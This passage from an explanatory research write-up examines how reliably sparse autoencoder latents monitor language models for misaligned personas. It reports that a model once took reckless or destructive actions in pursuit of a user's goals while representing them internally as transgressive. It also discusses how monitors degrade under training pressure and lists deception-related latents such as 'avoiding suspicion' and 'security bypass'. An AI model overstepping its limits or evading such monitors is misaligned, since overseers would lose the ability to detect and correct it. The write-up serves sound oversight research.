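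Ordinary monitoring puts no such pressure on the model, so this failure is not evidence that a read-only monitor would fail in the same way. The risk returns if developers train against the monitor's readings or repeatedly discard the models that trigger it. Keeping some latents, or a separate probe, out of training would be a sensible precaution.

### Using an SAE on a later version of the model

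Training a large SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train it on one version of a model and apply it to later ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) justifies this by noting that the SAE's weights are frozen, so any change in the latents after fine-tuning must come from the model. However, a latent may no longer represent the same thing. If further training rotated a persona's direction to a cosine of 0.6 with the latent's encoder vector, the rise of 0.8 in the worked example would shrink to 0.48, or 2.4 standard deviations. It could disappear if it no longer passed the SAE's activation threshold.

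Short fine-tuning probably affects few SAE latents. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning and found that most of the change fell on a small subset of latents. *DLM-Scope* (2026) ran a harder test, using a model that had been through a full round of chat training. It trained one SAE on the base model and another on the instruction-tuned version, then inserted each into the instruction-tuned model. The two SAEs worked almost equally well at every layer tested except the deepest. This was a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens, so the result may not carry over exactly to models that write from left to right. But it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' success in using a base-model SAE on GPT-4o.

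Repeated training is riskier for monitoring. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models over successive generations of training on model-written text. In Gemma, the original SAE gradually became worse at picking out known properties at the middle layer, and fine-tuning it on the newer model repaired much of the damage. The early layer barely changed. In the deeper layers, the SAE's reconstructions got much worse, but results on tests of individual latents did not decline as strongly or consistently.

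Reconstruction error is a poor check on a persona latent. *BLOCK-EM* reports that its SAE still reconstructed activations well when misalignment returned, and cites this as evidence that the latents had kept their meaning. It is some evidence, but a toxic persona is active on so few tokens that the SAE could misrepresent it completely with little change in the average error. A better check would repeat the steering test and run the new model on a fixed set of villainous and harmless texts to see whether the latent still separates them.

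Updating the SAE by continuing training from the old weights should keep most latents recognisable, but each may have a different typical activation, so the old thresholds no longer apply. An SAE trained from scratch may divide the persona differently, and the search for fragments has to start again.

### What developers do in practice

Anthropic's system cards give the most detailed public account of SAE latents in audits. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with latents, along with other interpretability methods, as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic's search of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts followed in April. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, the SAE came from a snapshot taken during post-training, which should reduce drift compared with a base-model SAE.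 Anthropic used gradient attribution to find causally important latents.

The summary lists latents such as "strategic manipulation", "snooping and stealthy investigation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". These look like pieces of deceitful behaviour rather than one deceitful character, so Anthropic is in effect already monitoring with a group of narrow latents. If 20 latents were independent, 18% of ordinary transcripts would pass Anthropic's top-1% threshold for at least one of them, which shows why Claude had to sort the flagged transcripts afterwards. Sorting can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover transcripts that no latent flagged.

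The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 continues to use evidence from model internals. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. For this finding, the card's abstract refers only to interpretability in general, not to SAE latents specifically.

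For monitoring live conversations, simpler probes seem to work better than SAEs. Mallagundla and Patel describe Constitutional Classifiers++, a jailbreak defense in which a probe on the model's activations does a first check with little compute and passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier. They also cite advice against using an SAE when the target is known in advance.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now judges its methods by measurable tasks on current models. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated. By that standard, SAE latents are useful in investigations, where a person or another model follows up each lead, but they have not yet proved good enough to be the only monitor for a persona that somebody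 can already describe.
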